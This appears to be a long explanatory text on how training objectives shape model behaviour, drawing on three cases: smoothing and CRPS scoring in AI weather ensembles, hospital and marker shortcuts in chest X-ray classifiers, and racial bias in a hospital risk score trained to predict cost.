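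Switching to absolute error does not solve the problem. In the five-cell example, the forecast that minimises it leaves out the storm altogether. When Subich and colleagues trained GraphCast further on absolute error, its medium-sized features became moderately sharper, but the fine detail was still too faint.

### Separating amplitude from correlation

The first repair changes the loss and keeps the single forecast. At one wavelength, let *a* be the amplitude of the forecast waves, *b* the amplitude of the real ones and *c* the coherence. The ordinary squared error at that wavelength is

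(*a* − *b*)² + 2*ab*(1 − *c*)

The first term penalises waves of the wrong size, and the second penalises waves that do not line up with the real ones. But the second term is multiplied by *a*, so a model can reduce it by making its waves fainter. Subich and colleagues replace *ab* with the larger of *a*² and *b*²:

(*a* − *b*)² + 2 max(*a*², *b*²)(1 − *c*)

Shrinking the waves below their real size now leaves the second term unchanged and increases the first. With *b* = 1 and *c* = 0.5, halving the amplitude lowers the original loss from 1.0 to 0.75 but raises the adjusted loss from 1.0 to 1.25. The adjusted loss is lowest at the true amplitude, however poor the coherence.

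Subich and colleagues trained the published GraphCast further on the adjusted loss. This took about 26 days on one graphics processor, compared with roughly a year to train a model of similar size from scratch. They report that effective resolution, the size of the smallest features that the model represents realistically, improved from 1,250 km to 160 km. The two figures measure different faults, because the original model had too little variation below 1,250 km, while the adjusted one has slightly too much below about 160 km in long forecasts. The adjusted model no longer made tropical cyclones weaker than in ECMWF's analyses, and it placed them as accurately as before.

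In theory, the repair must increase ordinary squared error, because the adjusted model no longer minimizes it. At a correlation of 0.5, the error of a single forecast would be 1.0 instead of 0.75 according to the formula. Subich and colleagues found little change in squared error, but they measured it on the average of nine forecasts that started at 12-hour intervals and were valid for the same moment. Averaging would hide most of the increase, since it smooths away details on which the nine forecasts disagree. Short-range precipitation forecasts got worse on a score for the whole group of nine. The researchers attribute this to rain being local and never negative, so that it does not behave like a sum of waves.

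### Scoring a whole ensemble

A single sharp forecast still has to put the storm in one cell. The second repair is to issue many forecasts, called an ensemble, so that some members put the storm in one place and some in another. Weather centres have done this for decades with physics-based models, by varying the starting conditions and adding random disturbances along the way. Early attempts to build ensembles out of models trained on squared error tended to give members that were too alike, according to Lang, Alexe and colleagues (2024), in *AIFS-CRPS*. They instead trained a version of ECMWF's model on a score for the ensemble as a whole, the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). For *M* members *x*₁, …, *x*_*M* and an observed value *y*, it is

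CRPS = (1/*M*) Σⱼ |*x*ⱼ − *y*| − (1/(2*M*²)) Σⱼ Σₖ |*x*ⱼ − *x*ₖ|

The first term is the members' average error. The second, which is subtracted, is half the average difference between members. Ephrati and Woodfield (2025), in *Trajectory learning for ensemble forecasts via the continuous ranked probability score*, explain that a wider spread would by itself lower the score, but it usually also raises the average error. With a single member, the CRPS is the absolute error. With very many members, it equals the Brier score for the question "will the value be above *z*?", added up over every *z*, and is therefore proper.

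The storm hits each of the five cells with probability 0.2. The expected CRPS for a cell is 3.2 if one of five ensemble members shows 20 m/s there and the other four show calm, 4 if all five show calm, and 6.4 if all five show the 4 m/s average. The ensemble with the right share of full-strength storms now gets the best (lowest) score.

Training on large ensembles is expensive, so Lang and colleagues used four members in a coarse model and only two in their quarter-degree one. With so few members the ordinary CRPS favours ensembles that are too narrow. Its double sum includes each member's zero difference from itself, which drags down the measured spread. The "fair" CRPS corrects this by dividing by 2*M*(*M* − 1) instead of 2*M*². For two members it becomes

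fair CRPS = ½(|*x*₁ − *y*| + |*x*₂ − *y*|) − ½|*x*₁ − *x*₂|

The correction creates a loophole. If the first member matches the observation exactly, the formula reduces to ½|*x*₂ − *y*| − ½|*y* − *x*₂|, which is zero wherever the second member lies. In a larger ensemble, if all members but one match the observation, the last can likewise take any value without affecting the loss. Heavy rounding, which machine-learning systems commonly use to save time, makes exact matches more likely.

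Lang and colleagues closed the loophole with the "almost fair CRPS", a mixture of 95% fair and 5% ordinary CRPS. The table compares the three versions for pairs of ensemble members when the observed temperature is 15 °C.

| Two members | Ordinary CRPS | Fair CRPS | Almost fair CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 and 15 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 17 and 17 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 15 and 25 | 2.5 | 0 | 0.125 |
| 15 and 115 | 25 | 0 | 1.25 |
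| 5 and 25 | 5 | 0 | 0.25 |

The almost fair version adds a penalty of 0.0125 for each degree a stray member is off. This penalty is tiny, but it gives gradient descent a slope to follow.

The last row shows that two members get a perfect fair score of zero whenever the observation falls between them. A model that always issued one absurdly low value and one absurdly high value would therefore score perfectly. AIFS-CRPS can't easily learn to do this, because its members share parameters and each receives independent random noise. One member's value can't depend on whether the other's is high or low, and if both are high, the error is enormous. The fair score is a sound objective only when members are drawn independently in this way.

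Lang and colleagues compared 50-member forecasts from AIFS-CRPS with those from ECMWF's physics-based IFS ensemble for February to September 2024. AIFS-CRPS scored better on most quantities, by 5–20% for many of those above the surface, and its members kept realistic detail throughout the 15-day forecasts. Its rain forecasts were better for about the first eight days and worse after that, probably because the members had become too similar. For some other quantities, the members were too spread out.

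It also did worse than the physics-based ensemble high in the atmosphere. Lang and colleagues think the cause was the loss's weighting of each level by its air pressure, which made an error at 50 hPa, about 20 km up, count a twentieth as much as one near the ground. The gap was smaller in the coarse model, whose training set a minimum for these weights.

ECMWF put its single-forecast AIFS into operation in February 2025. The ensemble version followed on 1 July, running alongside the physics-based system (ECMWF, 2025). Version 2 replaced the first ensemble version on 12 May 2026 and produces 51 forecasts four times a day, according to the model card for ECMWF's *aifs ens 2.0*. The upgrade had to coincide with a new version of the physics-based system, which supplies the starting conditions. ECMWF had found that the old AIFS ensemble performed worse when it started from the new system's data.

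### What a point-by-point score misses

AIFS-CRPS computes its score separately at each grid point and then averages the results. Suppose two neighbouring towns always get rain together, on half of all days. An ensemble that gives each town an independent 50% chance of rain scores the same as one that links them, because both are right about each town. But the first ensemble puts the chance of rain in both towns at 25% instead of 50%, which matters if the towns drain into the same river.

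Lang, Leutbecher and Maciel (2025) demonstrated the problem with sine waves in *A multi-scale loss formulation for learning a probabilistic model*. The truth was a wave of fixed length with a random starting position. The eight ensemble members were also randomly placed waves, and they varied the length of these. At any single point, a randomly placed wave has the same distribution of values whatever its length, so the fair CRPS was the same for every length they tried, including the correct one.

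One remedy is to split each map into a smoothed version and the remaining fine detail, compute the almost fair CRPS on each, and add the two scores. The larger features then no longer mask errors in the detail. In the sine-wave test, a version with three scales identified the correct wavelength.

They then trained two copies of AIFS-CRPS, one with the original loss and one with a two-scale loss, and ran both for every day of 2019. The skill scores were almost identical, but the maps differed. The model trained with the original loss, which scores each point separately, had too much fine variation, so its contour lines wobbled where the real field was smooth. The two-scale loss removed much of the excess. Training on squared error had produced the opposite fault, too little fine variation. Neither fault showed in the score that the model was trained on.

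A point-by-point loss does not always lead to poor spatial structure, because the model's design matters too. Google's WeatherNext 2 also trains on the fair CRPS at individual points, yet *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (2025), which introduced it, reports skilful forecasts of how the weather at different places varies together. AIFS-CRPS feeds in separate noise at thousands of locations. *Stochastically Perturbed Weights* (Adamov, Fuhrer and colleagues, 2026) describes each member of Google's model as having one set of random numbers that acts on the whole globe at once. That probably makes it hard for neighbouring points to vary independently. The same paper also lists FourCastNet 3, whose CRPS loss accounts for spatial scale directly.

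### Record-breaking weather

Smoothing should matter most for extremes, and early evidence suggested that it did. Zhang and co-workers tested the models GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi on record heat, cold and wind around the world. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) reports that all three underestimated how often records were broken and by how much, compared with HRES, ECMWF's single high-resolution physics-based forecast. Zhang and co-workers concluded that AI models have trouble extrapolating beyond the weather in their training data.

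The smoothing explains at least part of this without any failure to extrapolate. In the five-cell example, the 4 m/s smear forecasts the average perfectly but is 16 m/s too low in the cell that the storm hit. The shortfall grows if a check selects only stronger storms. A check limited to records also ignores false alarms, so it favours forecasts that predict extremes often. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) finds that HRES predicts records much more often than the AI models. It also finds that physics-based models typically do better when the test covers only extremes that occurred, and AI models when the score penalises false alarms more heavily than misses.

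The smoothed forecasts may contain more information about extremes than HRES does. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) applied the same statistical recalibration to each model before judging it, which can turn a muted forecast into a realistic range of outcomes. After recalibration, GraphCast beat HRES on record-breaking events for every variable and lead time considered. Van Velthoven and colleagues caution that the method fits the recalibration to the same data it is judged on, so the gain might be smaller for future records.

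Ensembles allow a more direct comparison because both kinds of model then issue probabilities. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, tested two Google models, WeatherNext 2 and GenCast, on heat over land in 2022. GenCast builds each forecast by gradually removing noise from a random starting map. Three days ahead, the two models' Brier scores for record heat were 24% and 21% better than the IFS ensemble's.

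| Ensemble | Records hotter than every member | Records observed for each one forecast, at three days |
|---|---|---|
| IFS | 39–45% | 1.48 |
| IFS with statistical correction | 9–16% | 0.72 |
| WeatherNext 2 | 9–17% | 0.97 |
| GenCast | 11–21% | 0.94–0.96 |

The share of missed records is a poor criterion by itself. The corrected IFS forecasts, for example, missed as few records as WeatherNext 2, but they predicted too many records, and their Brier score was only 14% better than the uncorrected ensemble's.

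These results depend on which data the forecasts are checked against. Wessel and colleagues mostly used ECMWF's operational analyses, which the Google models had trained on. Those analyses contain about 796,000 record-breaking cases for 2022 and ERA5 contains about 623,000, but only 317,000 appear in both. Against ERA5, the Google models lost most of their lead, and at some lead times the IFS ensemble had the better Brier score for records. Against readings from 5,778 weather stations, the Google models did better than the IFS again, but by a smaller margin. WeatherNext 2's Brier score for records was 10% better at 3 days and 19% better at 3.5 days. About half of the station records were still hotter than every member of either Google ensemble, compared with 62–63% for the IFS.

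Van Velthoven and colleagues compared four AI ensembles with the IFS ensemble, using a version of the CRPS that counts only the part of the forecast beyond the local record. Measured against ERA5, all four scored better than the IFS ensemble on record heat and cold at every lead time from two to ten days. Two days ahead, WeatherNext 2 improved the heat score by about 21%, but some 99% of the gain came from a useful reduction in false alarms, meaning that it gave less probability to records that did not happen. On the heat records that did happen, its ordinary CRPS was 3% worse than the IFS ensemble's.

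The results for wind were weaker. Three of the four AI ensembles beat the IFS ensemble at the record boundary, but GenCast-mini, a reduced version of GenCast, did worse at every lead time. Ten days ahead, WeatherNext 2 gave winds far beyond the old record about five times the probability that their actual frequency justified.

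## Chest X-ray classifiers judged by their error rate

The simplest way to judge a classifier, such as a program that checks chest X-rays for pneumonia, is by its error rate. If 1% of patients have pneumonia, a program that always answers "healthy" has an error rate of 1% but never finds anyone who is ill. Researchers call this problem class imbalance.

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) tested a neural network on 3,807 X-rays from Indiana University's patient network, of which 39 showed pneumonia. They set it to catch at least 95% of cases, as a screening programme might. It found 38 of the 39 but also flagged 77% of the patients without pneumonia, so its error rate was 76%. Answering "no pneumonia" every time would have given an error rate of 1%.

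### When mistakes have different costs

The error rate counts a missed pneumonia and a false alarm equally. Suppose instead that a missed case costs *M*, a false alarm costs *F*, and a patient has probability *p* of being ill. Answering "healthy" costs *pM* on average and answering "ill" costs (1 − *p*)*F*. The cheaper answer is "ill" whenever

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

If a missed case and a false alarm are equally bad, the threshold is 50%, which minimises the error rate. If a missed case is 20 times as bad, the threshold is 1/21, or about 4.8%. The flood barrier's threshold was slightly higher, at 5%, because raising the barrier cost 1 whether or not the flood came, whereas flagging a patient does harm only if the patient is healthy.

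If each missed illness adds 20 to the loss and each false alarm adds 1, always answering "healthy" for 1,000 patients, 10 of whom are ill, gives a loss of 10 × 20 = 200 and an error rate of 1%. A classifier that finds 8 of the 10 and raises 90 false alarms has a lower loss of 2 × 20 + 90 = 130, although its error rate is 9.2%.

This rule needs calibrated probabilities. If a model reports 1% for patients whose true risk is 10%, a threshold of 4.8% will miss them.

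### Surrogate losses

Gradient descent can't reduce an error rate directly, as the earlier rain example showed. Finding the model with the fewest errors by other means is also computationally intractable for many kinds of model, as Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe (2006) note in *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds*. Designers therefore train on a surrogate loss.

Let the model give each patient a score *f*, where a positive score means "ill", and let *y* be +1 for ill patients and −1 for healthy ones. The product *m* = *yf*, called the margin, is positive when the answer is right and large when the model is right by a long way. Two common surrogates are

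logistic loss = ln(1 + e^(−*m*))

hinge loss = max(0, 1 − *m*)

| Margin | Error count | Logistic loss | Hinge loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 1 | 2.13 | 3 |
| −0.5 | 1 | 0.97 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.47 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.13 | 0 |

Hinge loss and logistic loss both fall steadily as a wrong score moves towards the correct side of zero, so gradient descent has a slope to follow. Logistic loss is the earlier log loss with the probability written as 1/(1 + e^(−*f*)), so the patient's risk can be calculated from the best score. Under hinge loss, the best score is +1 for any risk above 50% and −1 for any risk below it. Patients with risks of 10% and 0.1% both get −1, so the scores can't be used to apply a 4.8% threshold.

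Bartlett and colleagues worked out when minimising a surrogate also minimises the error rate. For every patient whose risk isn't exactly 50%, a score on the wrong side of zero must have a higher expected loss than the best score. They call such a surrogate classification-calibrated. A convex surrogate, meaning one whose graph never bends downwards, meets this condition exactly when its graph has a single, downward slope at a margin of zero, as the graphs of logistic and hinge loss do.

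A loss equal to e^(−2*m*) for negative margins and e^(−*m*) for positive ones fails because its slope jumps from −2 to −1 at zero. The best score under this loss is exactly zero for every patient with a risk between one third and two thirds, so the score doesn't separate patients in that range who are probably ill from those who are probably healthy.

For surrogates that pass, the paper also bounds how much imperfect training can raise the error rate. If a model's expected hinge loss is within 0.02 of the lowest possible value, its error rate is within 2 percentage points of the lowest possible error rate. With squared hinge loss, the same 0.02 gap guarantees only that the error rate is within 14 points of the lowest possible.

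These results assume that the model can represent any function. Suppose a model can only multiply one measurement by a weight *w* and answer "ill" if the result is positive. Ten ill patients have a measurement of 1, and one healthy patient has a measurement of 20. Any positive weight makes one mistake and any negative weight makes ten. But the total hinge loss is lowest at *w* = −0.05, where it is 10.5, while every positive weight gives a total above 11. Training on the surrogate therefore produces a model that gets ten of the eleven patients wrong. Zhang and Agarwal (2020), in *Bayes Consistency vs. H-Consistency*, discuss follow-up work suggesting that the theory can be of limited value when the goal is to find the best classifier within a restricted class.

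Large neural networks are flexible enough to make this less of a worry. But the theorem concerns the error rate on the population the training data came from, and a hospital may want to use the classifier on different patients.

### The area under the ROC curve

Medical researchers often report the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, called the AUC or AUROC, which doesn't require choosing a threshold. As the threshold falls, a classifier flags more of the ill patients and also more of the healthy ones. The ROC curve plots the share of ill patients flagged against the share of healthy patients flagged, at every threshold. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen ill patient gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, with ties counting half. A perfect ranking gives 1, while guessing or always answering "healthy" gives 0.5.

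The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so dividing every probability by ten would leave it unchanged but ruin any decision based on a 4.8% threshold. It also doesn't depend on how common the disease is. In Indiana, the network that flagged 77% of healthy patients had a seemingly respectable AUC of 0.815, but only 1.3% of the patients it flagged had pneumonia, compared with 1.0% of all patients.

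The choice of threshold can matter most for rare findings. *Who Gets Missed in the Tail?* (2026) reports that one classifier missed 89% of cases of rare findings in the MIMIC collection of chest X-rays. A threshold rule designed for such findings lowered this to 81% without changing how the model ranked patients. Catching more of these cases also creates more alerts for staff to check.

### A network that recognises the hospital

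Zech and colleagues tested whether a neural network trained at one hospital would work at another. They collected 158,323 X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the Indiana network. The share labelled as pneumonia was 1.2% at NIH, 34.2% at Mount Sinai and 1.0% in Indiana. They trained neural networks on NIH images, Mount Sinai images or both, with no patient in both the training and test sets. They used all the Indiana images as an external test set.

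| Trained on | AUC at NIH | AUC at Mount Sinai | AUC on both pooled | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on both hospitals had an AUC of 0.931 on new patients from those hospitals, but 0.815 on patients in Indiana. Its AUC on the two hospitals pooled was also far higher than at either one alone. The AUC measures how often the network ranks an ill patient above a healthy one, and in a single-hospital test both patients come from the same hospital. In the pooled test, about 73% of the pairs match an ill patient from Mount Sinai with a healthy one from NIH, and a network can rank those pairs correctly by recognising the hospital.

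After an outside reviewer's comments, Zech and colleagues tested a model that ignored the images and ranked patients only by their hospital's pneumonia rate. Given pairs of one patient with pneumonia and one without, this model ranks 73% correctly and ties on the 25% where both patients come from the same hospital. Counting each tie as half correct gives an expected AUC of about 0.86. The measured AUC was 0.861, higher than that of any network tested within a single hospital.

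A separate network, trained to identify which hospital an image came from, was correct for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. One clue was the metal token that technicians place in the corner to mark the patient's left or right side. Covering the token would have done little to hide the source, because on average 36 of the 49 regions in an NIH image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% confidence.

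To test whether differences in pneumonia rates caused the gap, the researchers built five training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every set, 5% of the patients had pneumonia, but the share of those cases from each hospital varied.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC on both pooled | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
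| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the networks did at the hospitals they were trained on. When the diagnosis was equally common at both hospitals, the networks scored almost the same there as they did elsewhere. The Indiana figures are imprecise because they rest on 39 cases, and the 95% intervals for 0.641 and 0.732 overlap. In the main comparison, the network trained on both hospitals had the highest AUC in Indiana, so pooling the data did not visibly harm it there. However, its score on the pooled test greatly overstated how well it would do at other hospitals.

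The problem remains even when a network is trained on X-rays from a single hospital. At Mount Sinai, a network could tell portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department without error, partly because the departments used machines from different makers. Pneumonia rates were 41.1% on the wards and 32.8% in the emergency department.

### Why the shortcut is optimal

Shortcut learning is a form of gaming in which a model relies on a feature that predicts the label in the training data but isn't part of what the designers want it to detect.

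Zech and colleagues trained on log loss, whose optimum is the true chance of pneumonia given everything in the image, including signs of where it came from. In odds form,

odds of pneumonia = odds at that hospital × strength of the evidence in the lungs

Suppose a faint shadow is three times as common in patients with pneumonia as in those without. At Mount Sinai the odds of pneumonia before looking at the X-ray are 0.342/0.658 = 0.52, so the shadow raises them to 1.56, a 61% chance. At NIH the same shadow means a 3.5% chance. A network that ignored the hospital would estimate 26% in both places and have a higher loss. Because the network with the lowest loss uses the hospital, more images from the same hospitals or better training would only make the network use it more precisely.

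That 61% may even be correct for Mount Sinai. But part of the pneumonia gap probably came from labelling, because the software that labelled Mount Sinai's reports counted a case as positive even when the radiologist only raised the possibility of pneumonia. Doctors also already know where their patient is, and want to learn about the lungs from the X-ray.

Some shortcuts work at every hospital. Doctors treat a collapsed lung, or pneumothorax, with a chest drain, and many X-rays labelled "pneumothorax" show the drain. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study in which a network had an AUC of 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on images without. A classifier that detects drains could do well in tests at any hospital, yet miss the untreated patients who most need a diagnosis.

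### COVID-19 detectors

Early in the pandemic, several research groups reported networks that could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee rebuilt such networks and the kind of dataset used to train them. The 408 positive images came from a collection gathered largely from figures in scientific papers, and all 112,120 negative images came from NIH. A network could therefore get a perfect training score by recognising where each image came from, without detecting any disease.

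The networks scored well on held-out images from the same sources but lost half of their predictive performance on images from Valencia, Spain. Simpler networks did no better. The researchers also trained networks on the Valencia images, where positives and negatives came from the same region, and tested them on the original dataset. Performance again dropped sharply.

To find the shortcuts, the researchers mapped which parts of an image affected the answer and then edited those parts. When they swapped the left-or-right markers between a positive and a negative image, the predicted odds of COVID-19 rose about a millionfold for the negative image and fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive one. They also used CycleGAN, which hid details in maps in the earlier example, to make negative X-rays resemble positive ones and vice versa. It changed the lungs in medically plausible ways, but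 often changed markers and image borders too.

DeGrave and colleagues warn that testing on outside data can miss shortcuts. Their networks relied partly on how patients were positioned, which differed between positive and negative images in both datasets. Some of the performance that remained on the Valencia data may have come from this difference.

### What the remedies achieve

Giving missed cases more weight in the loss can correct for class imbalance or account for some errors being more harmful than others, but it doesn't remove the correlation between hospital and diagnosis. To remove it, designers have to rebalance the combinations of hospital and diagnosis, for example by repeating images of NIH patients with pneumonia until the pneumonia rates match across hospitals.

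Müller and Berens (2026) tested this on chest X-rays in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*. They trained classifiers to detect fluid around the lungs, using images selected so that 95% paired fluid with one sex and no fluid with the other. On a test set with the pairing reversed, a classifier trained the ordinary way had an AUC of 0.46, worse than guessing. Rebalancing raised it to 0.84. On a test set with no link between fluid and sex, rebalancing raised the AUC from 0.79 to 0.88.

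They also tried penalising overlap between the features the network used for the disease and those it used for the shortcut. Combining such a penalty with rebalancing added little on the X-rays (0.85), but it raised the AUC from 0.90 to 0.98 on eye scans with an artificial shortcut.

To rebalance the data, someone must know about the shortcut and have at least a few examples that contradict it. The COVID-19 dataset had none, because no source supplied both positive and negative images. In Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, the researchers advised that every hospital should contribute both.

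Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all patients. In the pooled data of Zech and colleagues, NIH patients with pneumonia make up only 0.9% of the images, so a network can fail on them without raising the average loss much. Worst-group training, also called group distributionally robust optimization, instead minimises the average loss of whichever group currently has the highest average loss.

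A large network can fit every group in its training data and still fail on new examples from the small groups. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) found that the method needs strong regularization, such as a penalty on large parameters or stopping training early. With regularization, the method greatly improved accuracy on the worst group and only slightly lowered average accuracy. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) points out that the method also requires a group label for every training and validation image. Hospitals often don't have those labels.

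Worst-group training has had modest results in medical imaging. On CT scans from several sites, *Towards Fair and Robust Volumetric CT Classification* (2026) reports an F1 score of 0.835, against 0.804 for ordinary training with class weights. F1 combines the share of ill patients flagged with the share of flagged patients who are ill. A poor choice of one setting lowered the score to 0.726, and the method could not help with a kind of data missing from the training set. The classifier that missed 89% of rare findings on MIMIC had also gone through worst-group training.

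Testing a model on outside data can show that its score on an internal test set was too high, though it doesn't fix the model. In *Assessment of a deep learning model for COVID-19 classification on chest radiographs*, a trained detector's AUC fell from 0.73–0.78 to 0.65–0.67 on a larger, more recent set of patients. *Revisiting Performance Claims for Chest X-Ray Models Using Clinical Context* (2025) instead rescored a model on a matched version of its test set. Its AUC fell from 0.879 to 0.722 for pneumothorax and from 0.707 to 0.624 for pneumonia.

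Researchers can also check a dataset for shortcuts before anyone trains on it. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks built to detect particular shortcuts. Tests with these networks showed that image sharpness and contrast predicted the diagnosis in COVIDx, a popular COVID-19 dataset, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals. This kind of check finds only the shortcuts that someone thought to look for. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) notes that networks can also use cues people can't see.

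Newer models that learn from both images and medical text still have this problem. Pedersen and colleagues attached small classifiers to the layers of one such model, MedCLIP, and trained them on NIH images to detect pneumothorax. The final classifier had an AUC of 0.840 on images with drains and 0.812 on those without, a much smaller gap than in the earlier study. But it was overconfident, and among patients without pneumothorax it was more confident when the image showed a drain.

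The size of the gap is uncertain because software had labelled whether patients without pneumothorax had drains. The researchers inspected five images themselves and found drains in three that the software had labelled "no drain".

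## A hospital risk score trained to predict cost

The designers of the chest X-ray networks had labels, however imperfect, for the disease doctors wanted to find. Often no such label exists, and designers must use a recorded quantity as a stand-in for what they care about. The quantity a model learns to predict is called its target variable. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a model that predicted its target accurately but passed over sicker patients in favour of healthier ones.

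The model is a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for "high-risk care management" programmes, which give people with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Places are limited because this help is expensive. By industry estimates, algorithms of this kind scored about 200 million people in the United States each year.

### Why the designers chose cost

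Ideally, a programme would enrol the patients who would benefit most from it. Finding them means estimating how each patient would fare with and without the programme, but no record shows both outcomes. Health systems therefore assume that the patients with the greatest need will benefit most and try to predict need instead, which is simpler, although no database records need directly.

Insurance claims record cost well, sicker patients generally cost more, and the programmes aimed partly to save money. Predicting cost was also standard across the industry, and the Society of Actuaries judged the ten most widely used algorithms by how accurately they did it.

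The algorithm uses a year of a patient's claims data, including age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, medications and past costs, to predict the patient's total medical cost in the following year. It does not use race. The hospital that Obermeyer and colleagues studied automatically marked patients for enrolment if they scored above the 97th percentile. Doctors reviewed patients above the 55th percentile and considered whether to enrol them.

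### Equal scores, unequal illness

The researchers had scores, claims and medical records from 2013 to 2015 for 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as white. All had insurance. Counting each patient once for every year of data gave about 100,000 patient-years.

Black patients were sicker on average than white patients, with 1.9 active chronic conditions against 1.2, so their larger share above the automatic threshold (17.7%, against 12% of all patient-years) doesn't show that the algorithm favoured them. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 conditions and white patients 3.8. Black patients also had higher blood pressure than white patients with the same score, by 5.7 mmHg, and worse diabetes, kidney function and anaemia.

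To estimate what this did to enrolment, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. The Black share of the group above the 97th percentile rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used each patient's health in the year the algorithm was predicting, which would not be available when making a forecast.

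The algorithm predicted cost accurately. Black patients with the median score went on to cost $5,147 a year and white patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. Anyone who audited the algorithm against its own target would have found little wrong with it. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that cost would also have passed a conventional validity check as a well-measured label.

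The disparity arose because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients. The gap was $1,801 a year between patients with the same number of chronic conditions, and $1,144 when the researchers held the specific illnesses constant. Black patients had less specialist care and inpatient surgery, and more emergency visits and dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues point to likely reasons including poor transport, competing demands from work and childcare, distrust of the health system and the way doctors treat Black patients.

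In an invented example, each chronic condition adds $2,000 a year to spending on a white patient and $1,600 to spending on a Black patient. A white patient with four conditions and a Black patient with five each cost $8,000 a year, so a perfect cost model gives them the same score. Better training cannot separate them, because the model already predicts their costs correctly. Removing race from the inputs does not help either, because past claims still reflect the lower spending on Black patients.

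Obermeyer and colleagues later wrote an *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, which *Patient-Centered Appraisal of Race-Free Clinical Risk Assessment* (2021) quotes. In their experience, algorithms that predict the wrong target are far more common than algorithms that predict the right target but do so inaccurately for some groups. They advise developers to worry about the target before the inputs.

### Three targets, one method

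Existing algorithms differ in data and training as well as target, so Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models to isolate the effect of the target. They trained all three in the same way on the same two-thirds of their data, again without race, and changed only the target. The first model predicted total cost. The second predicted avoidable cost, meaning the cost of emergency visits and hospital stays. The third predicted how many chronic conditions would flare up during the year.

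The researchers then took the 3% of patients with the highest predictions in the remaining third of the data and calculated how much of each outcome those patients accounted for.

| Target in training | Share of total cost | Share of avoidable cost | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
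| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model did best on its own target. When the target changed from total cost to chronic conditions, the patients ranked at highest risk accounted for 4.4 percentage points less of total cost and 4.3 points more of chronic conditions, and the share of them who were Black nearly doubled, to 26.7%. That figure is a better guide than the simulated 46.5% to what a change of target can achieve, because it comes from a model's forecasts.

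The models differed only in their target, so the experiment isolates the effect of that choice. The cost records were sound and the original algorithm predicted them well, so the fault lay in the objective, not in measurement or training. Any model that predicted cost accurately would produce the same disparity, however it made its predictions. This differs from the case of an X-ray network that has learned a shortcut, which reaches the right label by a method that fails elsewhere. A proper scoring rule would not have helped, because it rewards honest forecasts of whichever quantity the designers choose.

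Doctors did little to correct the scores. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled. Picking patients at random from those with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and the researchers found no statistically significant difference between the two figures. Picking the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions at each score level would have given 26.9%.

The researchers contacted the algorithm's manufacturer, which repeated their analysis on 3,695,943 commercially insured patients. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then trained the algorithm to predict an index combining health and cost instead of future cost, keeping the data, inputs and training process the same. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

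Some of that improvement follows from the design, because the new target included health and the test counted chronic conditions. The researchers worked with the company unpaid and had no other financial ties to it. They hoped to build the change into a later version, but the paper does not report that one was released.

### The case for cost, and the gaps in other labels

Some people predict cost because they care about cost itself, not as a stand-in for health. *Ethical Machine Learning in Health Care* (2020) notes that some developers want to find expensive patients to reduce total spending. An insurer setting aside money for next year's claims needs an accurate cost forecast, and the disparity in illness does not make the forecast worse.

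The argument is weaker for care management, even if the only aim is to save money, because a programme can't save much on a patient whose costs are high but unavoidable. Obermeyer and colleagues cite evidence that these programmes do not reduce costs overall. The programmes work mainly by preventing the crises that put people in hospital, but they increase spending on primary care and help at home. Avoidable cost is therefore closer to what a budget holder should want. The model trained on avoidable cost found 21.5% of it, compared with 18.7% for the total-cost model and 18.2% for the model trained on chronic conditions.

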